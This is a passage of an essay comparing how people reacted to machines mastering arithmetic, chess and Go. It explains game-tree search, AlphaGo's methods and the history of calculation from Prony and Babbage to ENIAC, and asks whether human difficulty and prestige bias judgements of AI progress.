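# Why machine arithmetic, chess and Go impress people differently, and whether this biases judgements of AI progress

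## The question, and how machines calculate and play games

Machines now outperform every human at arithmetic, chess and the board game Go, but people have greeted the three achievements very differently. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than anyone alive, and nobody is awed by it. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, made news around the world in May 1997 when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. So did AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, in March 2016.

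A common explanation is that people judge machines by human standards. The human difficulty of a task is how hard people find it, measured by the share who fail or by the time a skilled person needs. Its machine difficulty is how hard it is for a given kind of machine, measured by the machine's failure rate or by the computation and engineering required. Its prestige is the standing a culture gives to the skill, whatever the difficulty. On this explanation, people's admiration for a machine depends on the human difficulty or prestige of the task, and little on its machine difficulty. This matters because people have also read wins at chess and Go as signs of how close engineers are to general AI, a machine able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, and judging that distance by human difficulty or prestige gives wrong answers.

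### Admiring a feat, calling it intelligent, counting it as progress

*Learning to Play*, a textbook on game programs (Plaat, 2026), reports that some commentators called AlphaGo's moves beautiful and creative. Audiences at researchers' lectures asked whether computers had finally become intelligent and what more to expect from AI. Admiring the moves, calling the machine intelligent and drawing conclusions about the future are different responses, though they tend to occur together.

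Admiration is the hardest of them to get wrong. A crowd that cheers a marathon runner and ignores a cyclist who covers the same distance in half the time is not mistaken about their speeds. Likewise, someone can be moved by a game of Go and bored by a long multiplication without believing anything false. Admiration can rest on a false belief, for instance that the machine reasoned its way to a move as a grandmaster would, but then the belief needs correcting, not the admiration.

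Whether it is true to call a machine intelligent depends on what the speaker means by the word. Claude Shannon (1950) argued in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that people generally think good chess requires thinking, so a machine that played it well would force them either to accept mechanised thinking or to narrow their concept of "thinking". Narrowing the concept can be reasonable. If a method that is useful for nothing else can play chess well, then chess was a worse test of intelligence than people supposed, and they are right to drop it. The judgement is biased when it depends on something unrelated to the machine's abilities. For example, people might judge two machines with equally broad skills differently because one of them plays a game that professors like, or stop calling a machine intelligent merely because everybody owns one. The claim that people stop counting an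 ability as intelligence once machines have it is called the AI effect.

Evidence of progress is the easiest case to assess, because probability theory supplies a standard. A feat is evidence that general AI is near to the extent that the feat is more likely if general AI is near than if it is far off. Suppose someone puts the odds that general AI is near at 1 to 4, and a machine then wins at chess. If such a win is five times as likely when general AI is near, the odds should rise to 5 to 4. If a narrow system (one that does one kind of task and cannot transfer the skill) would be just as likely to win either way, the odds should stay at 1 to 4.

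The right multiplier therefore depends on how the machine plays. Among people it may well be large, since most people assume that a child who plays strong chess will be good at other things too. Applying that inference to machines relies on human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for a machine. Wrong multipliers amount to a bias only if they follow a pattern, such as being too high for feats that people find very difficult or prestigious and too low for feats that they find neither. Projection could then lead people to overestimate progress after a chess win and underestimate it when a machine acquires a skill that every four-year-old has. The second may be the greater achievement if Moravec's paradox holds (the claim that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse).

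### Multiplication

The schoolbook method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, shifts each result to its proper place and adds everything up. To calculate 47 × 86, it multiplies 7 × 6 to get 42, 4 × 6 to get 24 tens, 7 × 8 to get 56 tens and 4 × 8 to get 32 hundreds, which add up to 4,042. Two 12-digit numbers take 12 × 12 = 144 of these multiplications, plus the additions.

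The method never involves a choice. There are about 8 × 10²³ different pairs of 12-digit numbers, far too many for a table of answers, but a machine doesn't need a table because one short rule covers every pair. A person working without paper struggles mostly to keep track of the partial results, which a machine can easily store in a few memory cells. With paper, the same person finishes in a few minutes.

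A few games are just as mechanical. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles, and Shannon describes a rule that shows who can win. A player writes the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose unless the opponent makes a mistake. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101) have a single 1 in the middle column, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of three. That leaves piles of 1, 4 and 5, which make every count even. Engineers had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly when Shannon wrote. It didn't need to look ahead, because the rule evaluates any position exactly.

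### Chess

Nobody has such a rule for chess, and Shannon thought that probably nobody ever would. A machine could in principle follow every line of play to its end and work backwards, but Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ such lines. Programmers therefore settled on two approximations, which Plaat traces from Alan Turing's early work to Deep Blue. One is game-tree search, which chooses a move by working through possible moves and replies to a limited depth. The other is an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without playing the game out.

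Shannon's sample evaluation function takes its numbers from the advice in chess manuals. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king counts 200, more than everything else together, so that no gain can make up for losing it. Each pawn in one of three weak formations subtracts half a point, and each legal move adds a tenth. The function then subtracts Black's total from White's. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop and a pawn, and White has five more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 − 1 + 0.5, or +1.5.

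Such a score can be misleading on its own. When White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the count puts White a queen ahead, but that will no longer be true after Black's move. The program therefore searches ahead. In Shannon's worked example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine end positions to score. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so each White move is worth only the lowest of its three scores. The three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the one worth +1. This procedure, called minimax, works at any depth. The program scores the last positions and works back to the present one, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

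The number of possible positions grows very fast as a player looks further ahead in chess. A position has about 35 possible moves on average, according to *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986). Looking ahead three moves by each player (six plies) leads to 35⁶, or about 1.84 billion, end positions.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer as minimax while examining far fewer positions. In the nine-position example, suppose the program has examined all three replies to White's first move and found that move to be worth +1. The first reply it examines to the second move scores −7. It can skip the other two replies, because they could only lower the second move's value further, and White already has a better move. It rejects the third move in the same way once the first reply scores −6. The program has then examined five positions instead of nine.

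That saving depends on the order in which the program happens to look. Here it tried White's best move first, and twice came straight upon Black's refutation. *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* calls the ordering perfect when the program always considers the best move first; the order of the rest makes no difference. For that case Marsland gives a formula that Knuth and Moore proved. With W moves at every position and a depth of D plies, the number of end positions that need checking is

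W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round D/2 up and down. Three moves and two plies give 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, as above. Thirty-five moves and six plies give 42,875 + 42,875 − 1 = 85,749, which is some 21,000 times fewer than 1.84 billion. The exponent is halved because one good reply is enough to reject a move, and the program can skip all the other replies. For the same work, a program can look about twice as far ahead.

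Perfect ordering is unrealistic, since a program that already knew the best move would have no reason to search. Real programs approach it by searching to a shallow depth, then trying the best moves from that search first in the next, deeper one. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, measured how well this works in tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. At positions that the programs had searched deeply, and where a refutation existed, the first move they tried was sufficient more than 90 to 95 per cent of the time. Near the end positions, the figure fell to roughly 90 per cent, and to 75 per cent for the Othello program. Earlier chess programs had come within a factor of 1.2 to 2.2 of the theoretical minimum. The figure of 85,749 is therefore an ideal, but real programs come close enough to make it a fair guide to how many positions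 a six-ply chess search examines.

Some of the resulting play looks very odd to people. Every search stops at some depth, and its scores leave out any loss just beyond that point. Marsland describes a position in which a program is bound to lose its queen but can delay the capture past the eighth ply by offering four pawns, one after another. An eight-ply search then counts the four pawns as lost and the queen as saved. A human player who saw that the queen was lost would keep the pawns. Programmers reduce the problem by searching further wherever captures are pending, though Marsland found no theory of when to stop.

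Ensmenger (2011) points out in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that only the evaluation function requires knowledge of chess. Everything else is mechanical, so a faster computer automatically plays better. Shannon described the exhaustive method in detail but thought it would play slowly and weakly. He preferred a selective method, closer to a grandmaster's, that would examine only promising lines. But by the end of the 1960s, exhaustive programs so dominated computer tournaments that programmers had effectively given up the alternatives. This matters for judging AI progress because fast chess search and a table of piece values are of little use outside games that resemble chess.

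### Go

Go has simpler rules than chess but allows far more sequences of moves. Two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 by 19 grid, a group of stones with no empty point beside it comes off the board, and the player who surrounds more territory wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives about 35 legal moves per position and 80 turns per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³, possible sequences for chess and 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰, for Go.

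These two numbers explain less than they seem to. No chess program searches 10¹²³ sequences, so a larger total does not by itself make a Go program weaker. But a wider tree does limit how deep a program can search. Six plies of Go lead to about 244 trillion end positions, or 31,249,999 with perfect ordering, compared with 85,749 for perfectly ordered chess. A perfectly ordered search limited to 125,000 positions gets six plies deep in chess and four in Go. That is a real handicap, but faster hardware reduces it.

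Smaller games are a better test of whether size was the obstacle. *Computer Go* (2001), by Bouzy and Cazenave, who both wrote Go programs, compared published estimates of games' sizes with the strength of the best programs of the time.

| Game | Possible positions | Game tree | Best programs against the best humans, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10¹⁷ | 10³² | stronger |
| Othello | 10³⁰ | 10⁵⁸ | stronger |
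| Go-moku (five in a row), 15×15 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁸⁰ | game solved |
| Go, 9×9 | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁸⁵ | far weaker |
| Chess | 10⁵⁰ | 10¹²³ | equal or stronger |
| Go, 19×19 | 10¹⁶⁰ | 10⁴⁰⁰ | far weaker |

Go on the small 9 by 9 board has fewer positions than chess and a smaller tree, but programs were still poor at it. Bouzy and Cazenave thought the obstacle was the evaluation function, and rejected the explanation that few programmers had worked on the small board. (The table's 10⁴⁰⁰ for the full board is a rougher estimate than 10³⁶⁰, but the difference doesn't affect the comparison.)

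Counting pieces is very useful to a chess program but useless in Go. The simplest reason, given in Cazenave's *Strategic Evaluation in Complex Domains*, is that all the stones have the same value. Counting territory does not work well either, since a player who is behind in territory often has the better strategic position, and a stone from the opening can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) rated the best hand-written evaluation functions at the level of a beginner. A program that looks ahead and uses such a function to judge the positions it reaches will not beat a professional, however fast it runs.

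The first way around this problem was to do without an evaluation function. To score a position, the program plays many games from it to the end with partly random moves and averages the results. The moves in any single game make little sense, but if Black wins 70 per cent of the games, the position is probably good for Black. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) combined this averaging with a growing game tree, and the resulting program won a computer tournament on the 9 by 9 board.

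Monte Carlo tree search, as the method came to be called, repeats four steps. It follows the moves with the best record so far down the existing tree, plays a random game from the position it reaches, updates the record of every move along the way, and adds one new position to the tree. Moves that do well therefore get more trials. In an example from Gelly and colleagues, one move won six of its seven simulated games, while another lost its only trial and was not tried again. A well-designed program also adds a bonus for moves it has seldom tried, in case the first result was bad luck. Unlike minimax with alpha-beta, the method does not try to cover every reply. Plaat, who grew up with minimax, recalls that this upset the field's whole outlook.

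Within about five years, programs went from weak amateur play to professional level on the small board and strong amateur level on the full one. This fits Bouzy and Cazenave's diagnosis, since the boards had stayed the same while the way programs judged positions had changed. But the way they searched had also changed, so this is not a clean test. Programs using the same method also still played worse on the full board than on the small one, so board size made some difference.

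AlphaGo got the missing judgement from neural networks, which are large formulas with many numerical settings that a computer adjusts step by step to fit examples. Silver and colleagues first trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from games on an internet server to predict the move a strong human player had made. It predicted correctly for 57 per cent of new positions, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier system. They then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favour moves that led to wins.

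A second network, the "value network", takes a position and estimates who will win, which is the job that counting pieces does in chess. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so a network trained on whole games memorised them, with an average squared error of 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on others. The team then trained on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. One pass through the network was nearly as accurate as averaging games played out by the improved policy network, with a 15,000th of the computation.

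The search combines the policy network, the value network and quick simulated games. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of Q + u, where Q is the average result of that move so far and u is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N). P is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore tries moves that a strong human might play early on, but keeps returning to them only if the results are good. It scores each new position as (1 − λ)v + λz, where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one quick simulated game. Equal weights, λ = 0.5, worked best.

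Silver and colleagues also tested the programs with parts removed, and the results are the strongest evidence that judgement had been the larger obstacle. The policy network alone, playing without look-ahead, won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that simulated 100,000 games for every move. The full program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, while evaluating thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

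The same trade later worked in chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely from games against itself. It evaluated 80,000 chess positions a second and still won its match against Stockfish, then a leading conventional program, which evaluated 70 million. How hard a task is for a machine therefore depends on the kind of machine. Go was nearly hopeless for the kind of program that beat Kasparov, but much less so for one that could learn. AlphaZero's learning method also carried over from one game to another, which Deep Blue's piece values could not. A win by AlphaZero is therefore somewhat better evidence of progress toward general AI than a win by Deep Blue, though both machines only played board games.

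### Five explanations of unequal admiration

Multiplication takes 144 small steps in a fixed order. Championship chess took about half a century of work on search and hardware, and Go took nearly two decades more and a new method. Someone who judged machines only by how hard a task is for a machine would therefore also find AlphaGo much more impressive than a calculator. These three cases alone cannot show that people are biased, and distinguishing between the rival explanations requires other cases where their predictions differ.

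If people admire machines for doing what humans find difficult, they should admire a machine more when humans fail more often at its task or take longer to do it. Calculators don't fit this explanation well. Almost nobody can multiply two 12-digit numbers in their head, and people who can do it draw crowds, yet calculators get no credit for it. The explanation works only if people are thinking of multiplication with pencil and paper, which is slow but which most adults could manage.

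Ranking these feats by prestige gives a different order. Chess was long the game of kings and scholars, and Ensmenger shows how widely people took skill at it as a sign of general intelligence. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon called it "the intellectual game par excellence". If prestige explains admiration, admiration should vary from place to place with the standing of the game. A program that masters Go should impress people more in East Asia than in Europe, where few people played Go, and one that masters a less prestigious game should get little notice even if the game is hard.

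People may also be responding to whether they understand the method. Anyone who went to school can follow a multiplication, and minimax can be explained in a few paragraphs. AlphaGo's value network returns a number, but nobody can list the reasons behind it as Shannon could list the terms of a chess score. If understanding matters in this way, explaining a machine's method should immediately lower people's admiration for it, whether the machine is new or old. Of the five candidate explanations, this is the easiest to defend as good reasoning, because learning that a machine works by a narrow method is a reason to expect less of it elsewhere. But people would be wrong to mark a machine down merely because its method can be explained, since a general intelligence need not be mysterious.

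A champion's defeat is also dramatic. A match has a date, a prize and a named loser, so reporters can cover it, whereas calculators spread through shops and offices without any such event. This drama is not evidence about general AI, so it is a mistake to give it any weight when judging progress towards it. Drama alone also isn't enough to make a result famous. In August 1997, three months after Kasparov's defeat, a program called Logistello beat the world champion at Othello by six games to none, as Bouzy and Cazenave record, but few people outside the field have heard of it.

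The last possible explanation is familiarity, which implies that people admire a machine less as they get used to it. The Computer History Museum gives the example of search, defined broadly as any method that tries out possible paths to a solution, including game-tree search. Search was once the central technique of AI, but people now regard it as ordinary computing because route planners and database queries use some form of it. Familiarity is easy to confuse with understanding because explanations spread along with machines, but nearly everyone has used a calculator and hardly anyone could describe its circuits. If familiarity is the cause, the first calculating machines should have astonished the people who saw them.

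## Arithmetic: how calculation lost its standing as a sign of intelligence

### Pascal's machine

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal built the first prototype of his calculating machine in Rouen in 1645, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blaise Pascal*. He later wrote in his *Pensées* that the machine's results come closer to thought than anything animals do, but that nothing it does would lead people to say it has a will, as they say animals do.

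Pascal knew what every wheel in his calculating machine was for, and he still ranked its output above a dog's. He did not conclude that the machine reasoned. In *Divine Illumination, Mechanical Calculators, and the Roots of Modern Reason*, Dear (2010) argues that most philosophers of the time traced reasoning back to an insight owed to God, and that Pascal considered mechanical reasoning a contradiction in terms. Pascal's ranking also had little to do with how hard each task was for a machine. Only people did sums, while any dog could cross a crowded room and find its dinner, which no seventeenth-century machine could do.

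Few other people had much chance to be astonished. Pascal had little success selling his machine, and for the next two centuries such devices remained costly, hard to build and unreliable. They ended up in princes' cabinets of curiosities, as the historian of science Lorraine Daston (2017) describes in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*. She says in Gross's *An interview with Lorraine Daston* that Pascal himself advised owners to check the results by hand. She also cites the historian Matthew Jones, who found that eighteenth-century calculating machines, unlike automata, rarely led anyone to imagine an intelligent machine. This is some evidence against the familiarity explanation, since the machines were new and people still did not think them clever. But the evidence is weak, because a machine whose sums need checking is not very impressive.

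### Logarithms made like pins

The event that did most to change how people saw calculation was a project carried out without machines. In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony began computing a huge set of mathematical tables for the revolutionary government, to go with its new decimal measures. They included the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 200,000, which let a navigator or astronomer replace a long multiplication with an addition. Prony soon worked out that even with three or four able helpers he would not live long enough to finish. According to the English mathematician Charles Babbage, who quotes a French pamphlet in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), Prony was standing outside a bookshop when he noticed Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. He opened it at random to the chapter that explains the division of labour by the making of pins, and decided to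 manufacture logarithms the same way.

He divided the work among three groups. Five or six of the best mathematicians in France chose formulas that many people could use at once with the simplest arithmetic. Seven or eight competent mathematicians turned the formulas into numbers, handed out the starting figures and checked the results. The remaining 70 or 80 workers only added and subtracted.

The method of differences made this possible, and Babbage explains it with a table of squares. The squares run 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and the gaps between them are 3, 5, 7, 9, each 2 more than the one before. A worker who has reached 49, with a last gap of 13, adds 2 to 13 to get 15, then adds 15 to 49 to get 64, which is 8 × 8. The worker doesn't have to multiply anything, or even know what a square is. With logarithms, no column of differences stays exactly constant. But after taking differences of the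 differences a few times, the result is very nearly constant over a short stretch, so the trained mathematicians could supply fresh starting values at intervals and leave the others to fill in the values between.

Each worker did about 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, according to Daston. Two workshops did every calculation independently, so that a disagreement would expose a mistake. The results filled seventeen folio volumes. Babbage's account says that nine in ten of the workers knew no arithmetic beyond adding and subtracting. Legend has it that many were cooks and hairdressers whose noble employers had fled or been guillotined.

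Prony wrote in 1824 that the sheets with the fewest errors came particularly from "those who had the ...", people who he said led an almost automatic existence. He was recalling a project begun more than thirty years earlier, and there is no sign that he tested anyone's intelligence. Babbage was more cautious in 1832, claiming only that workers who knew no arithmetic beyond what the job required were usually more accurate than those who knew more. His claim is about schooling, and it could be true because better-educated workers took shortcuts or got bored. In that case, the difference in accuracy would be little evidence of how much intelligence addition takes.

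Babbage nevertheless concluded that a calculating engine would one day replace Prony's lowest group entirely. Their work, he wrote, "may almost be termed mechanical". The first of his two arguments was that if people who understand nothing of the mathematics can do the job reliably, the job needs no understanding, so a machine without any can do it. This is human projection, and it happened to give the right answer. But the reasoning is unreliable, because a hairdresser with no mathematics could also recognise a customer in the street, which no engine of Babbage's day could do.

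His other argument is much better and is directly about machines. He asks the reader to imagine three clocks, A, B and C. Each has a single hand and a string that, when pulled, makes the clock strike the number its hand points to. Every stroke of C moves B's hand forward by one, and every stroke of B moves A's hand forward by one. The hands start at 1, 3 and 2. When someone pulls the strings in order, A strikes 1, then B strikes 3 and moves A to 4, then C strikes 2 and moves B to 5. On the next round A strikes 4, and B's five strokes move it to 9. The numbers A strikes form the table of squares. The steps follow a fixed order and require no choices, a feature Edgar Allan Poe would soon contrast with playing chess.

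By the time of the book's later editions, Babbage had assembled about a ninth of his Difference Engine. That part worked well, but he never completed the rest, and Daston writes that the engine remained "a party entertainment". So in the 1830s it was easy to hire people to do addition and extremely hard to build a machine that could do it. Anyone who ranked skills by how hard they were to mechanise would have ranked addition highly. Babbage knew that difficulty first-hand, but he still described addition as labour that "can always be purchased at an easy rate".

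### What lowered its standing

Not everyone had come round to that view. When the Astronomical Society gave Babbage its gold medal in the 1820s, its president, Henry Colebrooke, still described calculation as intellectual, praising Babbage for substituting "mechanical performance for an intellectual process". Daston's central finding is that people inferred from the success of calculating machines that at least some calculation was mindless, rather than that machines could be intelligent. The people who did such calculation came to seem more mechanical. She dates the decline in calculation's standing to roughly 1800 to 1970.

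Calculation seems to have lost its standing before calculating machines were widely used, which makes it a doubtful early case of the AI effect. The first machine good enough to manufacture and sell was the Arithmometer, which the French businessman Thomas de Colmar invented in 1820. Only about 500 were sold between 1821 and 1865. Insurance companies began to use it widely in the 1870s, and complained that it kept breaking down. In 1933 a French survey of the available machines reported that scientists still mostly calculated in their heads, with pen, paper and printed tables. Prony had called his workers' methods "purely mechanical" more than a century earlier, when they had no equipment more advanced than quills.

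The word "mechanical" carried a social judgement. Medieval scholars contrasted the liberal arts with the "mechanical" arts, such as farming and cooking, and by Shakespeare's time English speakers used "mechanical" as a slur on people who worked with their hands. Daston tells Gross that the Marquis de Condorcet, who planned schools for the French Revolution, advised against learning multiplication tables by rote because it was merely mechanical. On this evidence, calculation began to lose standing when employers found they could give it to untrained people on low pay.

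But dividing calculation into steps did not lower its standing everywhere. The Royal Observatory at Greenwich gave its human computers printed forms that set out each calculation in order. Edwin Dunkin started there in 1838, aged seventeen, working twelve hours a day on the position of Mercury, and later became president of the Royal Astronomical Society. Greenwich computers also took turns observing the sky at night and could hope for promotion, whereas Prony's adders did one thing all day and had no prospect of advancement. The low standing seems to have come more from the combination of extreme subdivision and cheap hiring than from following a procedure.

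The machines did matter later. Around 1930 Leslie Comrie, who ran the British *Nautical Almanac*, replaced "old-time highly-paid computers" who worked at home with junior staff operating machines in an office, among them half a dozen unmarried women. Previously, the office had told one man with a master's degree to "do the Moon Transit" and received the finished copy four or five months later. With machines, the same job took six or seven people, who needed 100 to 120 sets of instructions between them. Georges Bolle, head of accounting at a French railway, had a motto for this approach: "First organize, then mechanize". Because every machine arrived with a new division of labour and a cheaper workforce, nobody can say how much of the fall in status in these offices was due to the machine.

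Better engineering also changed how far people trusted the machines. Until the late nineteenth century, a careful person had to check an unreliable machine. By the 1920s the roles had reversed, and people assumed that automatic calculation was accurate. Accuracy no longer seemed to depend on human attention, though the operators still needed plenty of it. Bolle thought that no one could stand punching cards for more than six and a half hours a day, or for more than fourteen days in a row. Psychologists of the period considered making oneself attend to a dull but necessary task the essence of an act of will and the highest expression of consciousness, but this did not raise the operators' pay.

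People were partly right to stop treating arithmetic as a sign of intelligence. If people with very little schooling can add accurately all day, accurate addition is poor evidence of any wider ability. But the low wages paid for calculation were not a good reason to think less of it. Observatories hired women with college degrees for about half of what men earned, and the wage an employer can get away with paying is not evidence of how much intelligence the work takes.

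### The calculating prodigies

Multiplying enormous numbers mentally is a harder case, since hardly anyone can learn to do it by filling in a form. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, people told stories of such feats as early signs of genius. Several great mathematicians had been calculating prodigies, including Leonhard Euler, Carl Friedrich Gauss and André-Marie Ampère. By the end of the nineteenth century, Daston writes, psychologists and mathematicians were insisting that these men were exceptions and that calculating virtuosi were hardly ever great mathematicians. She thinks it significant that treatises on calculating machines gave this argument so much room. The reasoning was that if calculating was mechanical, a mind that excelled at it must be mechanical too.

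That is a bad argument, because a person may reach an answer quite differently from a machine. The French psychologist Alfred Binet, who later became famous for intelligence testing, gathered better evidence in the 1890s through a long series of experiments on two stage calculators, Jacques Inaudi and Périclès Diamandi. He also tested Inaudi against four cashiers from the Bon Marché, a Paris department store. The cashiers had left school after the primary grades and had been adding up prices for about fourteen years.

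Inaudi lost to the best cashier at multiplying small numbers. In one case the cashier needed about four seconds and Inaudi more than six. Two of the cashiers also beat him at adding one- and two-digit numbers. With longer numbers Inaudi was faster, and none of the cashiers could multiply two four-digit numbers mentally, because they lost track of the partial results. The contest was slightly unfair to Inaudi, who worked best by ear and here had to read the figures. Even so, Binet had shown that ordinary people could match a prodigy's speed after years of practice, though not his memory for digits. Binet concluded that Inaudi's really prodigious abilities were his memory and "force of attention", both of which applied mainly to numbers.

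This is a sensible reason to stop treating fast mental arithmetic as a sign of general intelligence. Binet went further and described the prodigies as a "natural family". He wrote that they came from poor homes, were otherwise unremarkable or even backward, and as adults resembled "children who did not age". He allowed for a good deal of individual variety, but Diamandi, one of the two prodigies he studied most closely, fit the description poorly. Diamandi came from a family of grain merchants, had been top of his class in mathematics, knew five languages, and wrote novels and verse.

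The prodigies help in comparing explanations of why people admire some feats more than others, because their feat stayed about equally hard for humans. Multiplying five-digit numbers without paper was about as difficult in 1890 as in 1790. If people had judged the skill by its difficulty alone, its standing should have stayed the same, but it fell from a sign of genius to a vaudeville act. People still admired the feat after they stopped taking it as a sign of intelligence. Audiences paid to watch, and the French Academy of Sciences appointed a commission, which included the mathematician Henri Poincaré, to examine both men.

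### ENIAC and the "electronic brain"

By the 1940s, machine calculation should have been dull news. On 14 February 1946 the University of Pennsylvania and the US Army showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer with more than 17,000 vacuum tubes, which engineers had built in secret during the war to calculate the paths of shells. The mathematician Arthur Burks, who gave the demonstration, recalled in 1974 that he announced the machine would add 5,000 numbers and pressed a button, and that it finished within a second, before the reporters had looked up. At that speed, ENIAC could do 80,000 sums in 16 seconds, which would have taken Prony's eighty workers a full day at 1,000 sums each. Burks then had it calculate the path of a shell that takes 30 seconds to reach its target. ENIAC took 20 seconds, while a person with a desk calculator needed about three days.

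In *ENIAC* (1995), the computer scientist Dianne Martin studied 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles about the ENIAC computer. She found them in an archive of papers from a later court case and assumed that they were representative. She mainly analysed the headlines, sorting them by their nouns, adjectives and verbs. The *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* ran the headline "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein". Others called the machine a "magic brain", a "wonder brain" or a "man-made mental giant".

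She does not say how many of the 43 used such language, but she prints many of the headlines. Of the 26 dated the day after the demonstration, nine call ENIAC a brain. She also lists a tenth under "brain", "Mechanical Mathematician 'Brain Child' of Hopkins Man", but "brain child" only means that somebody thought of it. The *New York Times* headline was more sober, "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering". So the excitement was real and widespread, but many editors did not call the machine a brain.

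People marveled at ENIAC but took the office adding machine for granted. Prestige explains little of the difference, because arithmetic had so little left, though ENIAC may have borrowed some from Einstein and the atomic bomb. Familiarity explains more, since nobody outside the project had seen an electronic computer before. The press conference also added drama, with a wartime secret, a race against an artillery shell and a machine the size of a large house. Human difficulty mattered too, because editors measured the machine by how long people would have taken to do the same work. Several headlines reported that ENIAC did 100 years of mathematics in two hours, and one that it did the work of 20,000 people.

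ENIAC was also more remarkable than an adding machine, because it was faster and engineers could set it up for many kinds of problem, from weather forecasts to wind tunnels. A reporter who cared only about machine difficulty, or about progress towards general AI, would have had good reason to make more of ENIAC than of an adding machine. It is therefore an imperfect counterexample to the claim that calculation lost its standing as a sign of intelligence. But it does show that, however ordinary calculation by machine had become, a new machine could still make people talk of thinking.

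People involved with ENIAC tried to temper the excitement about it. The War Department said that ENIAC did not replace original human thinking. John Mauchly, one of its two inventors, told a school pupil who had written to him that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic". When *The Times* ran an article headed "An Electronic Brain", the British mathematician Douglas Hartree, who had used ENIAC, wrote to the newspaper, which printed his letter under the heading "A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought".

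Hartree gave his reasons in a BBC talk that December, which Allan Jones recovered from the archives in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (2016). He said new machines would be able to choose between courses of action by testing a result, such as whether one number was larger than another. He was willing to call that "a limited amount of judgement", but he refused to call the machine a brain because the programmer had to work out every possible course in advance. The physicist Donald MacKay argued similarly on air in 1950, explaining binary numbers and computer memory to show how banal the machine's basic operations were. Jones points out that this argument is weak because nobody could explain the basic operations of a human brain, so nobody knew whether they would sound any less banal.

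Alan Turing answered Hartree's argument in a 1951 talk. He said that most scientists probably regarded "mechanical brain" as "a mere newspaper stunt", but he did not think the idea absurd. He accepted that a machine does only what its programmers order, but argued that they need not know what their orders will lead to. Turing and Hartree hardly disagreed about the computers of the time, since Turing did not think that their programs behaved like brains either. They differed over whether a machine that follows orders could ever behave like a brain. Turing had the stronger argument, because someone can write out a rule in full without knowing everything it will do.

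### Awe in the surveys

The image of the computer as a brain persisted through the 1950s. The historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons and articles on the theme in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that the firm doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that. According to Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, office workers feared for their jobs, and computer makers ran a public relations campaign against the image. If people did become less awed by computers, the reason may have been this campaign rather than growing familiarity.

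Surveys are a better guide than headlines to what the public believed. In 1963 R. S. Lee surveyed Americans about computers, and his 1970 paper reported two separate attitudes, a belief that computers are beneficial tools and awe at a thinking machine. A person could hold both or neither. Martin lists some of the statements that went with awe: that computers "can think like a human being thinks", that there is no limit to what they can do, that they are strange and frightening, and that they stagger the imagination.

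These statements combine attitudes that people can hold independently. The belief that a machine has no limits is a forecast, and it was very wrong about the computers of 1963. People who were staggered by the machine were admiring it, which involves no mistake. Someone might also be frightened of a computer precisely because it does not think. We therefore can't infer from a high awe score which of these attitudes people held, or whether they had overestimated the machine.

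Martin argues that the press created the public's awe of computers. The survey statements do sound very like the headlines, and she reports that significant numbers of people still agreed with the statements in surveys in 1971, 1981 and 1991. But there was no survey before February 1946 to compare with, and nobody in these studies asked people what they had read, so the headlines are better evidence of what editors expected to sell than of what readers came to believe. The statements could equally resemble the headlines because Lee took his wording from the way people already talked about computers, which would owe something to the newspapers whatever readers really thought.

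P. R. Morrison's report on a 1981 Australian survey, published in 1983, emphasised worry about computers rather than lasting awe. Respondents feared that computers would take jobs, dehumanise people and control their lives. Morrison suggested that attitudes might have changed over the previous decade, but they might also have been different in Australia all along, since a survey in one country cannot show a trend in another.

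The more serious difficulty for the question of familiarity is that "computer" meant different things in 1963 and 1991. By 1991 many people had used one, and some still agreed that it was an awesome thinking machine. That seems to count against the idea that awe wears off with use, but these people were no longer judging a machine that did sums. None of the statements Martin quotes mentions arithmetic, so someone could have agreed with all of them and still been unimpressed by an adding machine.

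## Chess: what people expected of a winning machine and how they reacted

### Poe and the Turk

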